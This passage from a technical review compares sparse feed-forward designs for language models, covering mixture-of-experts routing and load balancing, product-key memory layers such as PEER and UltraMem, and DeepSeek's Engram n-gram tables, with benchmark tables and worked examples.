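The abstract's claim that the sparse models "match dense baselines" is overstated. The gap of 0.10 nats is about as large as the one for structured layers with 32% of the weights in a model of similar size, even though the trees keep all their weights. At 125 million parameters, mixtures of experts with the same share of idle weights did about as badly as the trees, so the gap probably comes from the sparsity and not from the tree shape. For the 2.7- and 6.7-billion-parameter models, the paper reports only training curves on a reduced dataset, which stay close to the dense ones. These results don't show how sparsity affects stored facts, because every 1.3-billion-parameter model scored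 25% to 27% on MMLU, close to guessing.

Sedghi and colleagues also timed a single layer on an A100. The dense layer took 3.03 milliseconds, trees of depth 4 took 1.08, and trees of depth 6 took 0.35, a speed-up of 8.7 times. Trees of depth 13 needed about 600 times less arithmetic than the dense layer, but the speed-up fell to 5.3 times. Each level must finish before the next can start, so a deep tree leaves most of the chip idle. The researchers describe their efficiency results as "theoretical and simulated potential". Training saved no computation, because the program computed every neuron and then discarded the outputs of those off the path.

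Most tokens also took the same few routes, and the leftmost path alone received more than half of the visits. A variant that balanced the visits had slightly worse perplexity, so the researchers kept the imbalance and tried deleting the least-visited neurons after training. In the 125-million-parameter model with trees of depth 7, they could remove up to 40% without a significant further loss. Deleting neurons would make the file smaller, unlike skipping them, but this model's perplexity was already 24% higher than the dense model's.

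## What do mixture-of-experts layers save, and what do they cost?

A mixture of experts also leaves most neurons idle for each token, but it skips them in large dense blocks, which suit a GPU much better than scattered neurons or deep trees. It clearly beats an ordinary feed-forward layer with the same number of activated parameters, but it has to store many times more weights. A dense model that used all those weights for every token would usually be better still if both models trained on the same text. The mixture can beat a dense model of the same file size when there is plenty of text and computing power limits the training.

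### From router scores to output

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe a typical current layer. It has E experts, each a small SwiGLU network, and uses K of them per token:

1. The router, a matrix with one row per expert, multiplies the token's vector x, and a sigmoid turns each product into a score between 0 and 1.
2. The program picks the K experts with the highest scores.
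3. It divides each of these K scores by their sum, so that the resulting weights add up to one.
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs under those weights.

If four experts score 0.60, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.50, and K is 2, the layer runs experts 1 and 3 and weights their outputs by 0.52 and 0.48. Many designs add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the scores.

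The mixture-of-experts idea is much older than the transformer. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used it in a recurrent language model with up to 137 billion parameters. The Switch Transformer later simplified routing to one expert per token, and DeepSeekMoE introduced shared experts and split the remaining experts into many small ones.

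### 120.8 billion weights, 2.4 billion in use

In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each of the 48 layers has 512 routed experts with a hidden width of 640, and the model width is 2,560. Nguyen and Trinh give these dimensions, and the rest is multiplication:

- one expert: 3 × 640 × 2,560 = 4.9 million weights
- one layer: 512 experts, or 2.52 billion weights
- the whole model: 48 layers, or 120.8 billion weights

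The router picks 10 experts per token, so one token uses 2.36 billion of these weights, about 2%. Together, the ten experts have 6,400 neurons, or 2.5 times the model width. The layer therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary gated layer of normal size, but it stores 51 times as many weights. The router adds 1.3 million multiply-adds per layer, less than 3% of the number the chosen experts use.

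### Keeping all the experts in use

Routers don't learn to spread tokens evenly. If nothing corrects them, they send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get little training. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, explain the common remedies. One adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = E × (f₁ · P₁ + f₂ · P₂ + …)

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i received and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. With four experts in equal use the penalty is 1, and with every token going to one expert it is 4. The weight of this penalty needs care, since too small a weight has no effect and too large a weight distracts the model from predicting text.

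DeepSeek's alternative adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step, raising it for experts that received too few tokens. In the example above, a bias of −0.10 on an overused expert 3 would lower its score to 0.45, so expert 4 would take its place. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weights in the sum still come from the original scores, 0.60 and 0.50.

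A router that is balanced on average will still overload some experts in a particular batch. Some programs reserve each expert twice the space it needs on average, which leaves at least half of the space empty. They may still drop tokens that don't fit, so that those tokens skip the layer. Li and colleagues found a small but consistent gain from software that never drops tokens. Most balancing settings gave similar results, though strong corrections could do harm with 512 or more experts.

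### Many small experts

A layer can activate a given number of weights in one large expert or in many small ones. Li and colleagues compared these options in more than 2,000 training runs, with up to 300 million activated parameters and 6.6 billion total parameters. The best expert size depended mostly on how many parameters the model activated. It was a quarter to a half of the ordinary layer's width with 50 million activated parameters, an eighth to a quarter with 110 million, and an eighth or less with 300 million. The experts in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are a tenth of its activated width, which fits the trend.

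Small experts allow far more combinations. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 of 512 experts, but only 51 ways to choose one of 51 experts that are ten times as wide. In Li and colleagues' runs, activating a single full-size expert also did worse than the trend. They suspect that training then adjusts only one row of the router per token, so it never trains the rows to compete with each other.

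Splitting seems to help only up to a point. In Sarkar and colleagues' runs, the loss fell as they split the ordinary layer's width into two and then four experts, but levelled off or rose slightly at eight.

When Li and colleagues split the ordinary feed-forward layer into two to eight small networks and ran all of them for every token, the loss rose at every model size. Zhang and colleagues' multi-head layers did gain from such a split, but in larger models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of a mixture came from its additional stored weights. The loss fell with every increase in stored expert weights, up to 128 times the activated ones.

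Shared experts gave equal or worse results, and mixing experts of different sizes in one layer gave no gain. The result for shared experts may not hold for larger models, since Qwen Team and DeepSeek use them in models that activate at least ten times as many parameters as the largest model in this study.

### The gain at equal activated parameters

The usual argument for mixture-of-experts layers compares models with the same number of activated parameters. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained two models matched in this way at DeepSeek, as baselines for a design with an n-gram table. Both have 30 blocks and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Each layer of the mixture has 2 shared experts and 72 routed experts, and uses 6 of the routed experts per token.

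| | Dense-4B | MoE-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion |
| Activated parameters | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Validation loss (nats) | 1.768 | 1.634 |
| MMLU (general knowledge exam) | 48.6% | 57.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 33.0% | 48.8% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things, many obscure) | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 35.5% | 58.4% |
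| HellaSwag (common sense) | 64.3% | 71.8% |

The mixture's loss is 0.134 nats lower, so it gives the average correct token about 14% more probability. This difference is larger than most of the penalties in earlier comparisons of smaller or sparser layers. The jump on TriviaQA fits the idea that capacity for facts depends on stored parameters. But arithmetic improved even more, so the additional weights help with more than facts.

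This comparison doesn't account for memory. The mixture stores 6.5 times as many weights as the dense model, and DeepSeek's table has no dense model with 27 billion parameters.

### Against a dense model of the same size

In a small experiment, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares mixtures of 84.7 million parameters, in which each expert is a single neuron, with two dense models. A mixture ended ahead of the dense model that did the same amount of arithmetic per token. The dense model with the same total number of parameters beat every mixture, but it did about 93 times as much feed-forward arithmetic per token.

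In that result, both models train on the same text, so the dense model also uses far more training compute. If both models use the same total compute, the mixture can train on more text. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model and mixtures with two and four experts, each with 1.1 billion total parameters. The mixtures needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token, so they could train on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens with the same compute, and both reached a lower loss than the dense model. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) makes its comparison the same way.

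Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, show how the two comparisons fit together. Sarkar and colleagues use

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ · N^γ · G^η) + e

where N is the number of stored parameters, D the number of training tokens, S the share of parameters that one token leaves unused, and G the number of experts into which the ordinary layer's width is split. The other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms fall with more weights and more text. The third is a penalty for sparsity that neither can remove, and the fourth is a further penalty that shrinks in larger models and with smaller experts.

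With their constants and G = 4, the formula gives the following for models that store 5 billion parameters:

| Activated parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 100 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.800 |
| 0.25 billion | 100 billion | 0.15 × 10²¹ | 1.883 |
| 0.25 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.706 |

The sparser model's loss is 0.08 nats higher when both models train on the same text, but 0.09 nats lower when both use the same compute, though it then needs ten times as much text. This advantage shrinks as the compute budget grows, because additional text helps less while the sparsity penalty stays. According to the formula, it would disappear when the less sparse model trains on about 4 trillion tokens and the sparser one on 40 trillion. That budget is well beyond the ones Sarkar and colleagues examined, so only the direction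 of the trend is reliable.

Other studies agree on the direction. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that for a fixed number of stored parameters, the best share of idle experts falls as the training budget grows and rises with model size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, also finds that the best activated share gets smaller as models grow. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for the memory of a gaming GPU, a single H100 and a server with eight H100s:

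| Training FLOPs | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

So a dense model is the better choice when the training budget is huge and the model has to fit on one small GPU. These figures are extrapolated from models of at most 5 billion parameters, and they are for mixtures that use one full-size expert per token, which Li and colleagues found to be a weak design. With smaller experts, a mixture might be the better choice in more cases.

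Dense models also beat Li and colleagues' mixtures at the smallest sizes, 10 and 20 million activated parameters. With 20 and 5 times as much training data, respectively, the result came close to that of larger models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites work in which mixtures with more than 50 billion parameters match or beat dense models at similar or lower activated compute.

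Nguyen and Trinh compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model, with Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model from the same family, on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. With two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens each, the models tied, at 49.3 and 49.9 points. With 96,000 tokens, the mixture solved an average of 26 out of 82 puzzle inputs, and a fine-tuned version of the dense model solved 13. On this test, a mixture with 125 billion stored and 6 billion activated parameters thus did at least as well as a dense model with 27 billion. The two models also differ in other ways, such as the mixture's n-gram table of 51 billion parameters.

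Among models with the same loss, Abnar and colleagues found that sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, but not on tests of world knowledge, common sense or language understanding. They suggest that the sparser models do too little computation per token, but caution that this needs more analysis. Letting the models write out their reasoning before answering helped mixtures more than dense models with a similar number of activated parameters.

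### When many users share the chip

When a mixture-of-experts model generates text for one user, it reads only a small part of its expert weights for each token. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at 16 bits, the chosen experts take up 4.7 GB per token, against 242 GB for all the experts. As with skipped neurons, larger batches shrink this saving. If each token chose its experts independently and evenly, the share of experts in use for a batch of B tokens would be 1 − (1 − 10/512)^B. The next table gives the number of feed-forward weights read per token, in billions.

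| Tokens per step | Experts in use | Mixture | Dense, same activated weights | Dense, same stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.36 | 2.36 | 120.8 |
| 32 | 47% | 1.77 | 0.07 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

Real tokens probably overlap more in their choice of experts, which would lower the middle figures but leave the pattern unchanged. Compared with a dense model of the same stored size, the mixture avoids almost all of the weight reads for one user and almost none for 256, though it still does 51 times less feed-forward arithmetic. Compared with a dense model that activates as many weights, it reads the same amount for one user but more once several users share the chip.

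Mixture-of-experts layers are therefore inefficient at moderate batch sizes. On an H100, an ordinary 16-bit layer is limited by memory bandwidth until the batch reaches about 316 tokens per step. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each expert processes only a fiftieth of the tokens, so the batch must reach about 16,000. A few long prompts can supply that many tokens, but generating text would require 16,000 simultaneous users, each adding one token per step.

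### Memory, traffic and offloading

The mixture has to store all its experts. On Nguyen and Trinh's four small GPUs, where the weights left little room for the key-value cache, the mixture at first produced only about a third as many tokens per second as the dense 27B model, even though it activates less than a quarter as many parameters.

Removing a quarter of the experts made room for a larger cache and raised the speed from 342 to 521 tokens per second. The smaller model solved grid puzzles in 87 of 246 attempts and the full model in 78, a difference that could be chance. Cutting to 288 experts per layer reduced the number of successful attempts to 66 or 58, depending on the method for choosing which experts to keep. Grid puzzles require few stored facts, so these scores are weak evidence about how much factual knowledge a pruned model retains.

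Training spreads the experts over many GPUs, so the program must send each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its experts and send the results back. Each expert also gets a small batch. With 4,096 tokens on a GPU, an expert in a layer like Qwen's would receive about 80, too few to use the arithmetic units fully. Sarkar and colleagues estimated the slowdown on 512 GPUs. The sparsest model they considered would take 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one, and in a separate comparison of expert sizes the estimated factor reached 2.66.

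These delays change which design is best. For a fixed number of FLOPs, their scaling law always predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest model in its range, which leaves 98.5% of parameters idle. But that model could not finish the planned training in five days on 32 GPUs. A less sparse design that fits the hardware has a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest model trained for the full five days. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leaves about 95% of its parameters idle.

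Routing can also make training less stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, compares a dense model of 14 billion parameters with a mixture that activates 3 billion of its 30 billion. It recommends the dense model for memory and stability, because the mixture's router can collapse onto a few experts and GRPO, a standard training algorithm, fails without changes. Qwen Team trained the router of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with AdamW because the router was unstable early in training with Muon, the optimizer used for most of the other weights.

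Storing idle experts in ordinary memory saves fast memory, but the program can't fetch them in advance. Cheng and colleagues point out that the router needs the token's current vector, which doesn't exist until the previous layers have finished. By contrast, the text alone determines which rows of an n-gram table are needed, so a program can request those early. If the experts of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next sat behind a link that carries 50 GB per second, fetching 4.7 GB per token would take 94 milliseconds, compared with 0.6 milliseconds from the fast memory of a GB300.

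### What attention learns instead

A sparse feed-forward layer can also change the attention layer next to it. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to a three-digit number, digit by digit. They compared a dense feed-forward layer with a mixture of four experts that had the same total number of weights but used only one expert per token. Every version learned to add perfectly. They then zeroed the feed-forward layer's output and counted how many digits the model still got right.

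| Feed-forward layer during training | Correct digits after its removal |
|---|---|
| Dense | 11.9% |
| Dense, as narrow as one expert | 23.7% |
| Mixture | 44.3% |
| Mixture with a random, untrained router | 49.1% |

Guessing would give about 10%. Attention had therefore learned more of the task in the models with mixtures. The narrower layer accounts for about 12 points of the difference, and dividing the tokens among experts accounts for another 21. Training the router seems to contribute nothing, since a random router had the same effect. The mixture also had enough capacity for the task, because its feed-forward part could still learn to add perfectly when the attention layer was frozen.

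The effect depended on the task. On addition modulo 113, which attention can't do alone, the mixture kept 7.5% of its accuracy and the dense layer kept 1.3%. On counting repeated tokens, there was almost no difference. The effect was also much weaker in the setting that matters most for large models, where a mixture activates as many weights as the dense layer and stores several times more. In that setting, a gated mixture with four times the total weights got 18.3% of the digits right, against 11.9% for the dense layer.

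If large models behave similarly, how much removing a feed-forward layer harms a model depends on which kind of feed-forward layer it trained with. A comparison of two feed-forward designs also reflects how the attention layers adapted to each one.

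## Can a large learned memory take the place of the layer?

For each token, a product-key memory fetches single learned vectors instead of small networks, and one layer can hold millions of these vectors. Replacing a few of a model's feed-forward layers with such memories can make it much better at trivia. Replacing many makes the model worse again, so the largest recent designs keep all their feed-forward layers and add memory alongside them.

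### Searching a million slots with 2,048 scores

A memory layer has N slots, each with a key and a value. It turns the token's vector x into a query, finds the k slots whose keys match the query best, and adds up their values. Reading k values takes little work, but finding them can take a lot. With 1,048,576 slots and keys of 512 numbers, scoring every key would take 537 million multiply-adds, compared with 8.4 million for a classic feed-forward layer of width 1,024.

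At Facebook AI Research, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, solved this by building the keys from halves. The layer stores two lists of √N half-keys, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, and the key of slot (i, j) is aᵢ followed by bⱼ. If the program also cuts the query into halves q₁ and q₂, then

q · key(i, j) = q₁ · aᵢ + q₂ · bⱼ

Suppose k half-keys in the list of a's score higher than aᵢ. Pairing each of them with the same bⱼ gives k slots that beat (i, j), so (i, j) cannot be among the k best. The same holds for the b's. The search therefore needs three steps:

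1. Score q₁ against all the a's and q₂ against all the b's.
2. Keep the k best half-keys from each list.
3. Add up the scores of the k × k remaining pairs and keep the k largest sums.

For example, three a's and three b's give nine slots, one for each pair. The a's have scores of 5, 2 and 1, and the b's have scores of 4, 3 and 0. For k = 2, the program adds only the top two a's to the top two b's, compares the sums 9, 8, 6 and 5, and picks the slots with 9 and 8.

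With 1,048,576 slots, each list has 1,024 half-keys of 256 numbers. Scoring them takes 2 × 1,024 × 256 = 524,288 multiply-adds, 1,024 times fewer than scoring full keys. For k = 32, the program then compares 1,024 sums. The number of multiply-adds for scoring grows with √N, so it only doubles when the number of slots quadruples.

Training cannot move one slot's key alone, as it could in an ordinary layer, because 1,024 slots share each half-key. This constraint seems to help. With 147,000 slots, Lample and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.7 with product keys and 22.1 with independent keys, and the independent keys left 90% of the slots unused.

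### A feed-forward layer with almost all terms left out

The memory's output is

memory(x) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … (over the k chosen slots only)

where softmax turns the chosen slots' scores into the weights w. This is the key-value form of the feed-forward layer with a million neurons, nearly all of them skipped. *MSN* (2026), which applies product keys to recommendation systems, likewise describes the output as a "sparse approximation" of a two-layer feed-forward network. Product keys find the neurons worth keeping without computing every match or training a separate predictor.

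Lample and colleagues run four searches per token, each with its own query matrix and half-keys, and each picks 32 slots from the same table. With a million slots and a width of 1,024, that makes at most 128 terms out of 1,048,576. The table holds 1.07 billion weights, 128 times as many as a classic layer, but one token uses only:

- 2.1 million weights to make the queries
- 2.1 million in the half-keys
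- 0.13 million in the values

That is about half of what the classic layer uses, and nearly all of it goes into the search.

A fixed value vector can only be scaled up or down. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (Xu Owen He, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives each slot its own neuron, which contributes wᵢ · σ(uᵢ · x) · vᵢ, where uᵢ is a learned input vector. The resulting layer, PEER, assembles a small feed-forward layer of up to 128 neurons for each token from a pool of a million. Each slot stores two vectors instead of one, which doubles the size of the table.

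### Lower perplexity for little extra time

Lample and colleagues trained models on 28 billion words of news. In a 12-block model, replacing one feed-forward layer with a memory of 262,144 slots lowered perplexity from 17.7 to 15.6. Replacing two layers lowered it to 14.8, and replacing three lowered it to 14.5. An ordinary model with 24 blocks reached 16.0 and took nearly twice as long to run, but it was also smaller. It had about 300 million weights outside the vocabulary table, compared with about 410 million for the 12-block model with one memory.

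The PEER experiments hold training FLOPs equal and replace only the middle block's feed-forward layer. On web text, the best dense model reached a perplexity of 18.31, product-key memory 17.36, a mixture of 128 full-size experts 17.12, and PEER 16.45. PEER's loss is 0.11 nats lower than the dense model's and 0.04 nats lower than the mixture's. The mixture is a weak baseline, since Li and colleagues found that smaller experts work better.

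### What the memory does for trivia

*Memory Layers at Scale*, by Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024), tested factual recall, which neither of the previous studies did. The team replaced either the middle feed-forward layer or three evenly spaced ones with memory layers. When there were three, they all read from one shared memory table. All the models in the next table except Llama 2 7B were built on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and trained on a trillion tokens, and they needed almost the same FLOPs. Llama 2 7B, in the last row, was trained on twice as many tokens with ten times the FLOPs.

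| Model | Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PIQA (everyday common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 32.6 | 7.8 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 31.5 | 8.1 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 42.5 | 12.3 | 73.3 |
| One memory layer | 3.4 billion | 39.5 | 9.8 | 72.3 |
| Three memory layers | 3.4 billion | 42.9 | 13.7 | 75.4 |
| Three, with 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 62.1 | 20.8 | 77.3 |
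| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 64.0 | 25.1 | 78.4 |

With three memory layers, the TriviaQA score rises by 10 points and the common-sense score by less than 3. But the mixture-of-experts model had four full-size experts, used one per token, and scored lower on TriviaQA than the dense model. It was probably a poor mixture, since DeepSeek's gained 16 points on the same test.

The memory also stores facts inefficiently. The largest model in this series has 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B but answers slightly fewer trivia questions correctly. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 277 GB, compared with 14 GB for Llama 2 7B. If a transformer can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, most of the memory must be close to empty. A trillion tokens may be too few to fill it, since each token trains only a handful of slots.

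Berges and colleagues also gave an 8-billion-parameter model about 64 billion memory weights. After a trillion training tokens, it scored higher than the dense version on TriviaQA (68.2 to 63.6) and MMLU (63.0 to 59.7). They report a significant improvement on coding too, but their results don't support that. The memory model solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems and scored lower than the dense version on MBPP, another coding test (42.2 to 44.2).

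Adding memory layers helps only up to a point. In one of the smaller models, the loss on TriviaQA answers was 8.34 nats with one memory layer, 7.20 with three and 7.73 with six. The memory layers share a table, so each extra one replaces an ordinary feed-forward layer without adding any slots. After about three, losing another ordinary layer raises the loss more than the extra memory layer lowers it.

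### Keeping the layer and adding the memory

*Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (Huang, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes UltraMem, a ByteDance design that keeps the feed-forward layers and adds three to six memory layers at intervals through the model, with 12 times as many weights as the dense model. The paper compares it with a mixture-of-experts model that uses two half-width experts per token.

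| | Dense, 1.6 billion | Mixture, 21 billion | UltraMem, 21 billion | Dense, 6.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per token | 3.2 billion | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion | 12.9 billion |
| TriviaQA | 39.7 | 59.6 | 66.4 | 57.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 26.4 | 29.5 | 30.6 | 31.1 |
| DROP (reasoning over a text) | 22.6 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 33.1 |

UltraMem gains 27 points on trivia and 4 on reasoning. The larger dense model has less than a third as many weights as UltraMem but does almost four times as much arithmetic. It scores lower on trivia and higher on both reasoning tests, which fits the idea that facts need parameters more than arithmetic. Some of the evidence is weak, though. Every model in the study scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU, about what guessing gives. At the smallest size, 151 million activated parameters, the mixture-of-experts model beat UltraMem on TriviaQA by four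 points.

*UltraMemV2* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, puts a PEER-style memory beside the feed-forward layer in every block. The paper compares this design with ByteDance's own mixture-of-experts model. Each model has 2.5 billion activated and 60 billion sparse parameters. The scores below are averages over groups of standard tests.

| | Mixture | UltraMemV2 |
|---|---|---|
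| Knowledge, after 1.6 trillion tokens | 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Maths | 64.4 | 61.2 |
| Code | 43.4 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge, after 250 billion more tokens of high-quality text | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Maths | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Code | 54.4 | 55.8 |

The memory model was initially behind on maths and code but caught up in later training. Doubling the table to 120 billion weights while cutting the slots read per layer from 768 to 256 lowered the overall score from 69.1 to 68.3. So beyond some size, reading more slots helps more than enlarging the table.

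Huang, Bao and colleagues also trained small open versions of the rival designs, matched in arithmetic and parameter count. A version of Meta's design with four memory layers did 0.075 nats worse than OLMoE, a mixture that runs eight small experts per token. This undercuts Meta's claim that its design beats mixtures, although the nine tests in this comparison included no open trivia quiz. UltraMemV2 roughly tied with OLMoE.

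Spreading the same number of slot reads over 20 layers instead of two raised UltraMemV2's scores by 4.3 points. Berges and colleagues found the opposite. Huang, Bao and colleagues suspect the results differ because their own design keeps every feed-forward layer, and the six-layer result at Meta is consistent with this explanation.

In newer work too, these memories mostly help with general knowledge. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) of Sakana AI replaced three of the 12 feed-forward layers in small models. An ordinary product-key memory lowered perplexity most on educational web pages, while a variant that rewrites its slots as it reads worked better on long documents. *Mixture of Chapters* (2026) reads the learned memory through attention instead of product keys and picks a part of the memory for each text. Because each slot is a separate row, *Sparse Memory Finetuning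 as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) can teach a model new material by updating only the slots.

### Idle slots and unstable training

Training changes a slot only when a query finds it, so slots that start far from every query may never be trained. In Lample and colleagues' test with a million slots, the model used 25.8% of them. Batch normalisation, which rescales each number in the query to a common average and spread, raised this to 80.3% and cut perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0. PEER uses nearly all of its million neurons, but unevenly. Its published measure of imbalance is the same as if about a third of the neurons were used equally and the rest not at all.

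Other remedies for uneven slot use are less dependable. Zhao and Jones add a training objective that rewards even use. Huang, Bao and colleagues tried a balancing penalty like the one used for mixtures of experts, which helped when a layer read 47 slots per token but hurt when it read 94.

Product keys also restrict which slots can be selected together. The second-best slot always shares a half-key with the best one, as in the nine-slot example. UltraMem therefore combines the two half-scores by multiplication through a small learned matrix instead of adding them. This lowered the loss by only 0.008 nats, out of a total reduction of 0.092 over a plain product-key memory. Gradually lowering the learning rate of the values reduced the loss by 0.022.

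Large memories can make training unstable, especially in small models. Berges and colleagues normalise the queries and keys when this happens, and UltraMem always does. Huang, Bao and colleagues also calculate the initial size of the values so that the memory's output varies as much as a feed-forward layer's. They found that training was very prone to diverge without careful initialisation.

### Scattered reads

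A memory layer does negligible arithmetic on the values, so it should run as fast as the chip can read them. PyTorch's standard operation for this ran at less than 400 GB per second on an H100, which can read 3,350. Berges and colleagues wrote new GPU programs that reached 3,000 and made the whole operation six times as fast. They still expect production use to take substantial engineering.

Memories compare better with mixtures when the model generates text for a moderate number of users. According to formulas from Huang, Min and colleagues, with 64 users a mixture layer reads 285 million expert weights per step and an UltraMem layer 5.5 million value weights. UltraMem generated text up to six times as fast as the mixture on an A100, and about as fast as the dense model. The speedup is much smaller than the drop in reads because attention and the rest of the model still take time.

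PEER's million single-neuron experts have not replaced larger ones. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists released models with 128 and 384 experts, and notes that reducing arithmetic stops saving time when each expert gets too few tokens. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) report in *MoRE* that PEER takes much longer to run than their own design at equal FLOPs. They keep ordinary small experts and split the router into two thin matrices, which at a width of 2,048 allows roughly 128 times as many experts for the same arithmetic. Routing arithmetic still grows with the number of experts, rather than with its square root as in PEER, but it consists of dense multiplication, which GPUs do well. Their models beat standard mixtures on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and matched them on reasoning.

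A table of 277 GB could sit in ordinary memory, because each lookup fetches only 128 values of 1,024 numbers, or 262 KB. Over a link that carries 50 GB per second, they would arrive in about 5 microseconds, plus the delay of each request. As with offloaded experts, though, the program can't request them until it has the token's current vector. *V-LUMEN* (2026), a memory for models that read images, computes the addresses once and reuses them in later layers, so only the first layer that uses the memory has to wait. Tables addressed by hashing the tokens, as in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), avoid this wait entirely.

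## Can a table indexed by the text supply the facts?

A table indexed by the text can supply many facts, especially those tied to a name. Two large open models released in 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have n-gram tables, in which a program looks up rows using only the last few tokens. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of the DeepSeek model's tables to zero, and the model lost 70% of its correct answers on PopQA, a quiz about mostly obscure people and things. But both models also keep a full mixture of experts. When DeepSeek trained two smaller models of equal size, one with a table and one without, the one with the table scored only 0.2 to 1.9 points higher on English trivia tests.

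### One phrase, step by step

Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek published the design, called Engram, in January 2026. Suppose a model has just read "Alexander the Great", and each word is one token. At "Great", the Engram layer takes these steps:

1. It replaces each token with a simplified one, so that "Great", "great" and "GREAT" all get the same number. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
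2. It takes the last two simplified tokens, "the great", and the last three, "alexander the great".
3. A hash function turns each of these sequences into row numbers. There are eight tables for each sequence length, so this gives 16 row numbers.
4. It reads the 16 rows and joins them end to end into one vector, e.
5. A gate compares e with the token's current vector and sets how much of e to let through.
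6. It adds the result to the residual stream, just before the block's attention layer.

The hash function is arithmetic with no learned weights. Suppose "the" has the number 5 and "great" the number 12. The function multiplies them by the constants 7 and 11 to get 35 and 132. It then compares the two products in binary, writing a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 167. The row number is the remainder after dividing 167 by the table's length, so a table of 101 rows gives row 66 and a table of 103 rows gives row 64.

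There are far more possible phrases than rows, so some unrelated phrases have to share a row. Using eight tables of different lengths reduces the effect of this sharing, because two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.

The gate handles much of the remaining noise. If h is the token's current vector and d the model width, then

gate = sigmoid( norm(h) · norm(W_K · e) / √d )

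and the stream moves from h to h + gate × (W_V · e). W_K and W_V are learned matrices, and norm rescales a vector so that its squared entries average 1. Two such vectors have length √d, so the formula comes down to sigmoid(√d × c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. In the 27-billion-parameter test model, √d is about 51. A cosine of 0.05 already opens the gate to 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 closes it to 0.07. Both released models take the square root of the number before applying the sigmoid and keep its sign, which makes these values 0.83 and 0.17.

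(In these models the residual stream runs as four parallel copies, each with its own gate. The original design also mixes in the gated vectors of a few earlier tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that this last step hardly mattered, and DeepSeek's released model leaves it out.)

The gates open mostly at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "the Milky Way" and "By the way". Chen and colleagues measured the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" and found 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The gates can also give the same row much more weight in one sentence than in another. For the words "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

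### What the early layers no longer have to do

A model without a table has to assemble the meaning of a name over several layers. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from 2024 in which a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its vector at "Wales" represents a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, a royal title in layer 4, and Diana only in layer 6. An Engram layer can add a vector for "princess of wales" in layer 2, but later layers still have to use the context to determine which princess it is.

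Cheng and colleagues think this frees the early layers for other work, in effect making the model deeper. They found that the vectors in layer 5 of a model with a table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of a mixture of experts without one. In a 12-layer test model, a single table also worked best in layer 2 and less well in deeper layers.

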